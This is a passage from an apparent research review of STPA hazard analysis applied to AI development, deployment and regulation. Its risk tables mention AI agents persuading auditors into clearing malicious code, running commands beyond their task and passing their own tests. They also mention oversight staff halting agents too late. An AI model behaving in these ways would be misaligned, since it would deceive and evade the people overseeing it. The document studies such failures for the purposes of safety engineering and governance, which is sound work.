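Several of these contexts would fail the test in the *STPA Handbook*. "The requirements reach the product team late" repeats the type of unsafe control action without describing when lateness is dangerous. A better context would say that engineers have already filtered the data and begun training, because the product team must then either start again or accept a flawed dataset. In the list for end use, one entry has the finished video spreading misinformation, and the table links it only to a fourth hazard, although the team defined only three for that stage.

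Product integration is the stage closest to a deployer's work. But the team modelled it on demonstration products such as those Stability AI and OpenAI had released for their own models, so the developer and the deployer were the same company. A separate deployer has to set the same filters with less knowledge of the model, and may have nobody to ask about it.

### What FMEA and STPA each found

After listing how each step can fail, an FMEA analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. For the step that removes sensitive data from the training set, the results were:

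- The filter removes nothing: 10 × 4 × 2 = 80.
- The filter removes only some of the sensitive data: 9 × 7 × 5 = 315.
- The filter also removes harmless data: 8 × 7 × 2 = 112.

Partial failure scores almost four times as high as complete failure because it is more likely and harder to notice. Checking that somebody ran the filter would catch a complete failure but not a partial one. STPA does not produce such a ranking. But the scores are one analyst's judgements, so the gap between 80 and 112 means little.

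Both methods revealed a problem that the authors had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove new English words, or words that only certain groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model could fail to understand artists from those groups.

Only STPA found problems between teams. The responsible ML team's delay in setting filtering requirements is linked to all three hazards of the data stage: poor image-caption pairs, harmful content and a lack of diversity. In the control structure for product integration, the product team tunes the model but never sees the results from the image filter, which the responsible ML team designs. The product team may therefore set the wrong limits and not find out.

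FMEA produced some entries missing from the published STPA tables. In one, the prompt filter fails on Arabic written in Latin letters. In another, an artist picks an image that could harm a particular audience. STPA could not have produced the second because picking an image was not among its three control actions for end use.

The comparison is limited because the same person led both analyses from the same notes, so one could have influenced the other. The scopes also differed. The team listed seven steps in the filmmaker's work but applied FMEA only to entering prompts, generating images and selecting them. Sharing the storyboard with the client and acting on the client's comments were left out, and FMEA might have found the same misunderstandings there that STPA did. The finding about the two teams is more convincing, because going through a list of filtering steps doesn't lead an analyst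 to ask when one team must tell another something. An FMEA of the handover itself could still have found the problem.

### The same case in PHASE

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) turns STPA into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its generative-model case reuses the 2023 text-to-image analysis, with the same 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

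The second reading does add causes. In one loss scenario, the responsible ML team does not update a filter's threshold, so the product runs with a value that may have been chosen for a different use. For example, a threshold chosen for a children's drawing app would block ordinary anatomy in a product that makes illustrations for medical students. The team may be short of time, or it may be unclear who is responsible for the setting. In other scenarios, the responsible ML team has too many reviews to finish before the launch, or the product team describes the intended use so late that the reviewers have to guess. A stricter filter would not fix any of these problems.

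PHASE sorts unsafe control actions into three groups: a component that works badly, a poor design choice or misuse, and a failure of communication. It also describes a class of loss scenario, which it calls unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a model's abilities faster than its safeguards adapt. The class is important, but "unique" overstates the difference, because STPA already treats an out-of-date process model as a cause of accidents, and updates change other software too. AI models differ mainly in how much an update can change them and how hard the change is to predict.

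The guideline also describes a Dutch hospital that is developing a model to warn of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback and the doctor is the controller. Requiring doctors to act on it makes the alarm a control action and places the software above the doctor in the diagram. A deployer can therefore make an advisory model a controller by changing a workplace rule, without modifying the model or telling its developer.

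### Assistants for planners, analysts and engineers

STPA exercises on language models have concentrated on people who ask a question and act on the answer. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024), Schulker, of the US defence-funded Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, considered a tool that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. The hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer, and the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information.

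Of the 17 unsafe control actions, 16 belong to the software or its connections. For example, the retrieval program, which looks up passages for the language model, provides irrelevant records, or the model gives an answer that is not factual. The other is "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs". Here the controller is the person using the tool, and the missing control action is checking the tool's answers, but the entry gives no context.

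Without a context, the entry supports only the constraint that people must check every answer, which would use up much of the time the tool is meant to save. A context would allow a more specific constraint. In an invented example, a staff officer passes on an answer without checking it when the tool has retrieved an order that a newer one has replaced. The constraint could then be that the tool must show the order's date and status beside each answer.

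Schulker used the list mainly to choose tests, by matching each entry to the kinds of measurement available for language models. Some of these kinds of measurement had no bearing on the losses. In January 2024, Schulker found nothing in the research literature on language models that would help measure the entries about cybersecurity and information security, such as giving access to unauthorised people. That gap may have narrowed since.

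Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, built on Schulker's slides in work for the US Department of Defense. They considered a retrieval-based assistant, a language model that draws on a collection of documents, in the hands of a fictional intelligence analyst. The user acts at two points, first by entering a query and later by taking an action or decision based on the output. They reduced the hazards to six scenarios and rated each one:

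| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices an answer of unacceptable quality | high | high |
| A malicious user succeeds in producing malicious content | high | moderate |
| The user relies on the assistant too much or too little | moderate | moderate |
| The user cannot correct an answer of unacceptable quality | low | high |
| The user does something unauthorised with the assistant | low | moderate |
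| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | low | low |

The published analysis has no table of unsafe control actions, but its top scenario is easy to restate as an unsafe control action. The controller is the analyst, and the control action is answering a question from senior leaders. The action is unsafe when the assistant's answer is wrong but shows no sign of it. Charnetzki and Pomales supply questions that would define this context more precisely, such as whether the documents contradict one another and how users will judge whether an answer is good enough.

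Charnetzki and Pomales recommend only tests with real users for cases where users cannot correct a bad answer, or rely on the assistant too much or too little. Deployers cannot replace these tests with scores from the model's developer, because the problem depends on the deployer's own screens, training and deadlines. The exercise is weak evidence that STPA discovers new hazards, because Charnetzki and Pomales took their hazards from existing literature, including a risk profile by the US standards agency NIST, and then organised them. The ratings are also an addition to STPA.

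*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) applies STPA to the use of language models in safety-critical work. The user, a safety engineer, is the controller, and the control action is using the model's output in an analysis or a decision. The paper identifies risks in how the tool behaves and in how people interact with it, and proposes validation practices and training for engineers.

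For example, an engineer might ask a model for the hazards of a braking system and accept a list that omits a hazard the engineer would have found alone. Training can teach the engineer that models leave things out, but it will not reveal this omission. A rule that engineers write their own list before looking at the model's might reveal it. Zafar and colleagues say more empirical research is needed to find out whether their proposals work in practice.

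*Who Analyses the Analyser?* places more of the protection in the tool itself. One hazard in the paper is that somebody tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis. An engineer who checks every step of the reasoning could still miss this, because the reasoning may be sound but based on the altered description.

These exercises barely cover the organisation that decides to adopt an assistant. Schulker's list omits deploying the question-answering tool before anyone has tested it and keeping it in service after repeated errors. Hong and colleagues come closer with a case in which data scientists modify language models that call other programs. But none of the exercises examines what happens when a separate developer replaces the model that a deployer's product runs on. The deployer might accept the new version without testing it, stay too long on an old version with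 a known fault, or switch back after users have come to depend on the new one. Each would be an unsafe control action that a deployer could look for using STPA's four types.

### A city's benefits software and its watchdogs

The exercise that examines public oversight in the most depth concerns software much simpler than a frontier model. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed Dutch city that publishes an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with details such as their purpose, data and legal basis. The register listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired. The researchers chose to study Avola, a rule engine that applies the written rules on welfare benefits to a claimant's data and recommends a decision to a caseworker. Avola contains no language model, so the study is useful here for its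 treatment of the institutions around a tool.

Eight people took part: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and one person each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The study team interviewed the city employees, drafted a map of the system from the register and other documents, and held a first workshop with the four outsiders. Six of the eight participants then each corrected the map in one of two three-hour sessions, one for city employees and one for outsiders. The study team merged the six maps into one control structure and did the rest of the STPA themselves. No caseworkers, benefit claimants or software developers took part.

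The groups noticed different parts of the system. City staff added the political bodies above the tool, including the aldermen, who approve or reject such systems before deployment. The two civil society participants added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked whether the risk assessments applied to the version of Avola in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, though one of them called the meeting between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

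The main unsafe control action is a caseworker approving a wrong recommendation. This might happen when the claimant's personal records are out of date, a possibility the ombudsman's staff raised. Caseworkers may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law. They may also have a reason to agree with it, since they may have to justify any departure from a recommendation in writing for quality-control staff to check. The same kind of incentive problem can delay a shutdown at a developer.

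Other entries concern failures to learn from mistakes. Nobody requests a change to the software, so the designer does not correct it. In the scenario behind these entries, staff handle complaints one at a time and never add them up, so a fault affecting hundreds of claimants looks like hundreds of separate disputes.

The published table also lists citizens, the ombudsman and civil society groups as "unable" to contest a decision or respond to a complaint. In STPA, these inabilities fit better as loss scenarios than as control actions, because a control action is a command that somebody gives or withholds. In one such scenario, the ombudsman fails to challenge a faulty rule because the available documents do not describe how the city tested it.

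The register recorded only that the city had carried out the risk assessments. The researchers obtained the assessment on fundamental rights and found no evidence of violations, but its answer on Avola's error measurements described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The aldermen rely on such assessments when they approve a system, so they could approve one without seeing an error rate. This is the public-sector equivalent of deciding on a release before tests are complete. The published excerpt of the analysis contains no entry for the aldermen's approval.

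With eight participants and one rule engine, the study cannot establish how public oversight of AI usually fails, and its four loss scenarios are hypothetical. It does show that outsiders can improve a control structure, since they added controllers and complaint channels that the register left out. But the diagram shows the data protection authority only as a place to send complaints, although the authority can also give orders.

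The other exercises have similar limits. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say they did not focus on internal or external governance when setting the boundaries of their cases. No published exercise analyzes a regulator's order to suspend a model.

### Who can order a model off the market

Some regulators already have this power. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities can separately require a company to withdraw or recall an AI system, meaning a product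 built on a model, if it poses a risk and breaks the rules.

European privacy law lets data protection authorities ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority did this to OpenAI in March 2023, and ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities order a provider to suspend a service in serious cases or when the provider refuses to correct a breach. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

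The United States achieved a similar result through its export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export law, however, is not designed to judge whether a model is safe to use. California's SB 53 relies on reports and financial penalties and gives the state's emergency office no power to halt a model.

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, would go further. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, by Buie-Moltz, describes both. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and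 Lori Trahan, would require risk management, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments.

In STPA's terms, the first bill supplies a control action and the means to carry it out, while the second mostly supplies feedback. If only one became law, officials might lack either the information to know when to act or the means to do so. A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, and it lapses if that hasn't happened when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

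### Suspending a model, in four types

The table below is an illustration created for this reference, and its entries are not taken from any published exercise. The controller is a regulator, and the control action is an order to suspend a model. The two hazards are that people can keep using a model with a dangerous, uncontained fault (R-1) and that people who depend on a model lose it and have no safe substitute (R-2).

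| Type | Context | Hazard | Safety constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | the model is helping attackers break into hospital networks, and its developer has refused to restrict it | R-1 | The regulator must order a suspension within a fixed time once the evidence passes an agreed threshold, unless the developer has already acted |
| Given | hospitals use products built on the model and have no fallback | R-2 | The regulator must exempt essential services or make sure they have a substitute |
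| Given, but too narrow | other versions with the same fault are still running | R-1 | The order must cover every version that has the fault |
| Given too late | attackers have already made their own copies of the model | R-1 | The regulator must be able to issue a temporary order before its investigation is complete |
| Given out of order | deployers of essential services have not yet heard about the suspension | R-2 | The regulator must warn those deployers before the order takes effect |
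| Stopped too soon | the developer reports a fix that nobody independent has tested | R-1 | The order must stay in force until independent evaluators confirm the fix |
| Applied too long | evaluators have confirmed the fix, and deployers have moved to a less safe model | R-2 | The order must lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons |

Suspending a model can do harm even when it looks cautious, just as withholding a release can. For example, a regulator might suspend a model overnight because it is good at hacking. If the nurses' tool from the earlier example runs on that model, the tool would stop working during a shift, even though the problem has nothing to do with nursing. A narrower order could block only the dangerous use, or only new customers, and leave the tool running.

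Some of the constraints conflict. A regulator that must act before completing its investigation may not have time to find out which hospitals use the model. It could resolve this by keeping an up-to-date list of essential services and the models they depend on. Only deployers can supply that information, so the regulator needs feedback from them long before it needs to give an order.

A regulator may issue an order late, or not at all, for several reasons that call for different remedies. It may not know about the danger. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI connected its models with the intrusion only after the intrusion had ended, so a regulator that depended on OpenAI's reports would have found out even later. An order could then have prevented a second incident but not the first. A regulator may also receive the evidence but have too few people who can understand it, in which case more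 specialists would help. They would not help if officials already understand the danger but lobbying persuades their superiors to wait. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for not acting would at least make that decision visible.

A shutdown order can also fail after the regulator issues it. If people have downloaded a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), the developer cannot switch off their copies. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that developers remain able to shut down their systems would help only with copies they still control.

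Regulators who readily suspend models may receive less of the information they need to decide on later orders. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they feared punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where a company may know about a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Recall systems need to reward companies for coming forward and penalise those that do not act. Buie-Moltz notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, while a model's behaviour varies with its instructions and surroundings.

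These are expert opinions, and there is little evidence yet on how AI developers respond to the threat of suspension. OpenAI disclosed the July breach even though California's reporting law did not require it, but at the time no American regulator had a general power to shut down its models. A regulator with that power could promise never to suspend a model solely on the basis of a prompt report, and could treat concealing an incident as a reason to consider suspension.

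## Comparing the findings with AI risk registers

Published AI risk registers already cover most of the exercises' findings under headings such as "governance failure", but they seldom specify the decision or who makes it. The value of the exercises therefore depends on how much these headings help someone prevent such a failure. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI system.

### What the registers contain

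The AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is a good place to start because it compiles other registers. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, classified by domain and by cause. The seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and limitations of AI systems.

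The causal classification records who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail to classify, 42% come from the actions of AI systems and 38% (37% in another passage of the paper) from human decisions. The repository therefore holds roughly 560 risks that start with a human decision, so registers cover more than the behaviour of models. But the classification allows only three causes: human, AI and other. It can't be used to pick out the decisions of a developer's leadership, because a fraudster who clones a voice and a chief executive who releases a model too early both count as "human".

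About 13% of the risks arise before deployment, when evaluators test a model and leaders decide whether to approve it, and 62% arise afterwards. Slattery and colleagues observe that human-caused risks before deployment receive very little attention. They also acknowledge that "before" and "after" simplify a cycle in which companies keep retraining and updating their models. A model that staff already use while evaluators are still testing it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

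Two subdomains are most relevant to the exercises. "Competitive dynamics" accounts for 1% of the risks classified by domain and appears in 21% of the documents. "Governance failure" accounts for 4%, or about 60 risks, and appears in 27% of the documents. Its definition begins "Inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development". The longer description in the paper's supplement lists three difficulties, all concerning law and regulators: liability for harm is hard to assign, rules change more slowly than the technology, and companies know more about their models than regulators do. Most of the exercises' findings concern how a company divides duties among its own staff, which the description does not cover.

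The repository's selection rules partly explain this gap. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about how to assess risk, documents limited to one category of risk, and documents that discuss the sources of risk only in very general terms. A hazard analysis of one company's coding agent could be excluded on more than one of these grounds. They also discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition of a risk, such as a heading about regulation that did not explain how regulation itself could do harm.

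Two official documents are shorter and combine a list of risks with suggested responses. The US standards agency published one of them, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. It lists twelve risks of generative AI, from help with weapons to environmental damage. One risk, "human-AI configuration", includes relying on a system too much. Another, "value chain and component integration", covers parts that a company takes from others and cannot properly check. Much of the document consists of suggested actions, such as setting criteria for switching a system off.

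The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Their other duties include assigning responsibility for these risks within the company and reporting serious incidents.

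Companies' frameworks tend to list the fewest risks, and the lists change. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 paper by Andrew Maynard, describes one such change at OpenAI. The company's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because it did not fit a framework aimed at severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI included much of the same risk as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements.

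Maynard calls a risk that loses its place in this way an orphan risk. The paper compares documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and proposes four filters that determine which risks a company keeps on its list: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether anybody can audit the response, and how much of a competitive disadvantage acting on the risk would create. The filters are an interpretation of what the companies published, not evidence of what their staff discussed. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU Code had named it, which could mean that the filters are weaker there or that regulation had already changed the list. Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies compared.

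The severity filter would exclude most of what STPA finds. For example, if a company never replies to an employee's report of worrying behaviour, the problem is easy to measure and cheap to fix. The unanswered report does not itself kill thousands of people, but it matters because it lets the behaviour continue. STPA includes such lapses by tracing each one to a hazard and then to a loss.

### A matching test

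The table below compares ten findings from the exercises with the AI Risk Repository. The selection and the grades are this reference's own. There are three grades:

- **Same decision:** the register names the same kind of decision by the same kind of actor.
- **Category only:** the register names the harm, or a broad category that covers the decision, but not the decision.
- **Neither:** the register names neither the decision nor a category that would lead a reader to it.

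The comparison uses the paper's definitions and longer descriptions of the 24 subdomains, so one of the 1,725 entries could match a finding more closely. The definition of governance failure ends with "inability to manage AI risks appropriately", a phrase that does not count as a category here because it would cover every possible finding. The table identifies subdomains by name rather than number because the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers two of them in the opposite order from the paper.

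| Finding, as an unsafe control action | Exercise | Closest text in the register | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety officer lets staff use a model before its audit is complete | Carlucci and colleagues | Competitive dynamics: "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems" | Category only |
| Oversight staff stop an agent too late, after it has done harm | Carlucci and colleagues | AI pursuing its own goals: "resist human attempts to control or shut them down" | Category only |
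| The incident team does not reply to an employee who reported an agent's behaviour | Carlucci and colleagues | Governance failure: "ineffective governance" | Neither |
| A company upgrades a model and leaves its monitors as they were | Carlucci and colleagues | Governance failure: "oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development" | Category only |
| A developer does not report an incident to the regulator in time | Carlucci and colleagues | Governance failure: "asymmetry of information between technology companies and regulators" | Category only |
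| A company accepts an agent's code because it passes tests that the agent wrote | Carlucci and colleagues | Lack of capability or robustness: "oversights, undetected bugs, or errors in the design process" | Neither |
| An auditor clears malicious code after the agent has won the auditor's trust | Mylius | AI possessing dangerous capabilities: "convince humans to believe things that are irrational or false" | Category only |
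| The team responsible for ethical requirements sets the rules for filtering training data too late | *Beyond the ML Model* | Exposure to toxic content: "harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content" | Category only |
| A user does not check a tool's answers | Schulker | Overreliance and unsafe use: "trusting, or relying on AI systems by users" | Same decision |
| An agent runs commands that go beyond its task | Carlucci and colleagues | AI pursuing its own goals: "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals" | Same decision |

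Six of the ten findings match only a category in the risk registers, two match an entry about the same decision, and two have no match. The two full matches concern the AI agent and the person using a tool, so the STPA exercises add little to the registers in those areas. Schulker's entry on the unchecked answer gives no context, so it is no more specific than the register.

The eight remaining findings, including the one from *Beyond the ML Model*, are all decisions by people inside the company, and the register lists none of them. For the late halt, the register describes an AI that resists being switched off, whereas the agent in the exercise would have stopped at once if somebody had given the order. A company that prepared only for resistance might still take two days to use a shutdown mechanism that no agent could defeat.

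Both findings without a match in the risk registers involve information that never arrives or can't be trusted. The finding about tests comes from a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation. An agent writes code, an engineer submits it, and the company adds it to the shared codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent habitually overlooks some kind of error, its tests won't catch it either, and new code containing that error will pass. Like the team's finding on model upgrades, this one is based on reasoning, not on data from a company.

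Other graders could reasonably disagree with several rows. A more lenient grader might grade the unfinished audit as "same decision", since the register mentions developers releasing unsafe systems, although that entry is about public release under competitive pressure and the exercise concerns a permission for staff. The same grader might also treat the two unmatched findings as cases of weak governance. A stricter grader might not give the last row a full match, because acting against human goals is much broader than running one extra command. "Category only" would remain the most common grade in each case. The proportions are weak evidence about the exercises as a whole, because the ten rows are a deliberate mixture of controllers and not a random sample.

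The choice of register matters more than these borderline cases, because the exercises look more original beside lists of harms than beside lists of duties. California's law and the EU Code both require a developer to report serious incidents, so the row on reporting would match them on both the decision and the actor. The Code also comes close to covering unanswered reports. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include staff using internal reporting channels and the company acting on what they report, though this falls short of telling the employee what happened.

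### Old failures or new requirements

A sceptic could accept every finding in the table and still argue that the exercises only restate what the registers already cover. In Mylius's most detailed scenario, a team delays shutting down an agent because the company wants its research finished. Anyone who has seen "competitive dynamics" in a register would already expect such pressure to affect safety decisions. Similarly, missing owners are an example of weak governance, and reviewers who trust an agent too readily are an example of overreliance. On this view, STPA produces a longer list of familiar failures, each assigned to a job title.

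None of the exercises compares its results with a register, so they do little to rebut this. Carlucci and colleagues compare theirs with what they call model-focused assurance, which means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They argue that such tests would not have revealed their findings. This is true but a modest claim, since no test of a model could show that a company has nobody in charge of pausing it. They say they could not compare their results with an established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI because none exists. In their impact statement, they nevertheless claim to identify "hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address". Some of the findings may well fit that description, but the paper contains no comparison that would establish it.

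Mylius instead compared the findings with the safety case sketch on which the exercise was based, and found several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Mylius points out that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so improving on it is a weak test. Mylius also concedes that other systematic approaches "may arrive at similar outcomes", but claims that STPA has an advantage over unstructured methods, such as workshops and discussions among experts, which Mylius describes as the usual practice in companies' safety frameworks.

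Defenders of the exercises can reply that a familiar category such as "overreliance" is too general for a company to act on. Carlucci and colleagues describe a reviewer who receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. After reading the explanation, the reviewer tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask whether the intention was sound. They stress that time pressure is not the cause, so a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be affected too. Showing reviewers the code before the explanation might help more than telling them not to rely too much on the agent, which would probably achieve little. The exercise suggests this remedy because it describes the circumstances in which the reviewer goes wrong.

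Similarly, the register lists the risk that AI systems may persuade people, while Mylius traces the auditor's mistaken clearance to three causes: the agent can send persuasive text to the auditor, auditors are not rotated, and suspicious code gets no second check. The company can change each of these without knowing how persuasive the agent is.

The next table shows how far such detail can take an auditor. The requirements are this reference's own, based on the findings.

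| Heading in the register | Requirement based on the finding | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | Engineers must test the monitors on a new model before staff can use it | The date of the test against the date staff got access |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Reviewers must record a first opinion of the agent's code before they see its explanation | Whether the review software hides the explanation until then |
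| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | A second person must confirm any decision to clear suspicious code | Two names on a sample of cleared cases |
| Governance failure | The incident team must tell each reporter the outcome | The share of closed reports with a reply |

An auditor can carry out each of these checks without judging whether the company's governance is good in general. An auditor with only the heading would have to invent the checks, and two auditors might invent different ones.

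This specificity has drawbacks. A requirement that names a safety officer goes out of date when the company reorganises, while a register heading such as "governance failure" applies to any company at any time. Long lists of requirements also create work. Registers were never meant to produce requirements on their own. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, where an experienced safety manager could turn a heading into a good requirement without STPA.

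The main disagreement is over that last possibility, and an experiment could address it. Two teams with similar experience would receive the same documents about a company. One would work from a register and the other would use STPA, and outsiders would then compare the resulting requirements without knowing which team had written them. If the lists were much the same, the sceptic would be right and companies would not need to learn STPA. The closest work in the AI literature compares STPA with FMEA on a text-to-image product, but one person led both analyses.

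### Comparisons in other industries

Radiotherapy departments have used both FMEA and STPA for years. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One of them, which Pawlicki led in 2016, applied both methods to stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims intense radiation at a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, 8 of which scored high enough to count as high-risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios, without ranking them.

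FMEA's 132 failure modes outnumber STPA's unsafe control actions, but STPA's 472 scenarios outnumber the failure modes by more than three to one. Neither comparison is a sound way to rank the methods, because a failure mode can have several causes. Another radiotherapy team in the review listed 57 failure modes with 165 causes. The totals also do not show how many of the scenarios were new and how many were already somewhere among the failure modes.

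Counts can also differ a good deal when the method stays the same. Hindmarsh and colleagues list two STPA studies of the Halcyon treatment machine, one with 144 unsafe control actions and the other with 110. In an FMEA study of radiosurgery, three sites found 104, 135 and 146 failure modes. The gap between 132 and 83 in Pawlicki's study is larger than these, but not by enough to show that the method caused it.

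STPA showed less of an advantage in a comparison on a car. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. An earlier study had applied STPA to the system and identified 14 inadequate control commands in the first step. The team then applied FMEA to the same system and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". They compared the methods qualitatively and did not set out to decide which one finds more.

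The kind of FMEA they used may help explain the result. It covered software as well as hardware, and its causes included faulty interfaces, timing problems and security breaches. One of its failure modes was unnecessary braking, which an STPA analyst would record as an unsafe control action of the "given" type. Analysts who use FMEA this broadly look for more than broken parts, which removes much of the usual contrast with STPA.

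*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) comes closer to the test that AI lacks because it compared how well people performed with different methods. STPA users scored 12% higher for effectiveness than FMEA users, and 21% higher than users of fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. STPA users also took 22 minutes longer on average than FMEA users. Participants found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, which is some evidence against the view that STPA is unusually hard to learn. However, an exercise measured in minutes is far simpler than an analysis of a company.

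Requirements matter most to the defenders' argument. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* evaluated how well they are generated by STPA and by Functional Hazard Analysis, which considers how each function of a system could fail. It concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts. A frontier developer with its agents, monitors and review software fits that description fairly well.

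These results are more modest than Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, plus many more causes. They are consistent with STPA having some advantage that takes more time to obtain and disappears when the other method is applied broadly enough. They support Mylius's concession more than they support the sceptic. FMEA and fault trees are structured methods that take an analyst through a particular system step by step, which a register does not do, and none of these studies tested a register.

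### What registers list and the exercises miss

The exercises that list losses only to a developer largely leave out two categories of harm in the repository. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 19% of the repository's risks and appears in 77% of its documents. It includes unequal access to the benefits of AI, worse jobs, the energy and water that data centres use, and what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls "homogenization of cultural experiences". Discrimination and toxicity make up another 14% of the risks.

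Considering a wider range of losses would help STPA analyses find more social harms. *Beyond the ML Model* counted diversity and creativity among its losses and found decisions that reduced them, and the chapter on the global political economy of AI included jobs and the concentration of power. But STPA is poorly suited to some social harms. If millions of people each use a model to write one product description, no single decision is unsafe, yet advertising language may become duller and copywriters may lose their work.

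An analyst could look for a controller who deals with the combined effect of many AI outputs. Since 2023, some magazine editors have closed online submissions because they received so many AI-written stories. Closing submissions is a control action, and it could be unsafe if it also shuts out new human writers. An analysis limited to an AI company would not include those editors. For harms such as the loss of a shared sense of what is true, it is hard to identify any controller. A risk register has an advantage here because it can list a harm without identifying one.

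The magazine example comes from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, who examined 499 publicly reported incidents. They recorded who suffered harm and which failures led to it, often more than one per incident:

| Stage of the failure | Occurrences | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | false statements presented as fact (56) |
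| Design | 112 | problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | failure to anticipate a plausible use (6) |

Malicious use played a part in about 40% of the incidents in Li and colleagues' data, mostly through faked pictures, voices and videos. The STPA exercises cover it very little. Barrett and colleagues exclude people who try to subvert control, and the studies of coding agents focus more on the agent than on criminals who might use it. Most of the harm in Li and colleagues' data also fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of faked pornographic images. These people are not controllers, and the exercises at developers do not include them among the stakeholders whose losses count.

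The nine failures at release are also weak evidence that the exercises have been looking in the wrong place, because Li and colleagues use "release" for something narrower than the decision to launch a model. The heading covers poor information about a model's limits and the failure to foresee how people would use it. The team recorded the failures closest to the harm, so if a company launched a model before its evaluators had finished and the model then invented a court case, the incident would count as a false statement. An early approval could have contributed to any number of the 499 incidents without appearing in the totals.

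In some incidents, two decisions combine to cause harm. When lawyers submitted AI-written filings that cited invented cases, Li and colleagues recorded both the model's false statement and the lawyer's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both. This is close to how STPA treats accidents, and they say they drew loosely on the method's first two steps. They could not go further because public reports do not describe the control actions inside a company.

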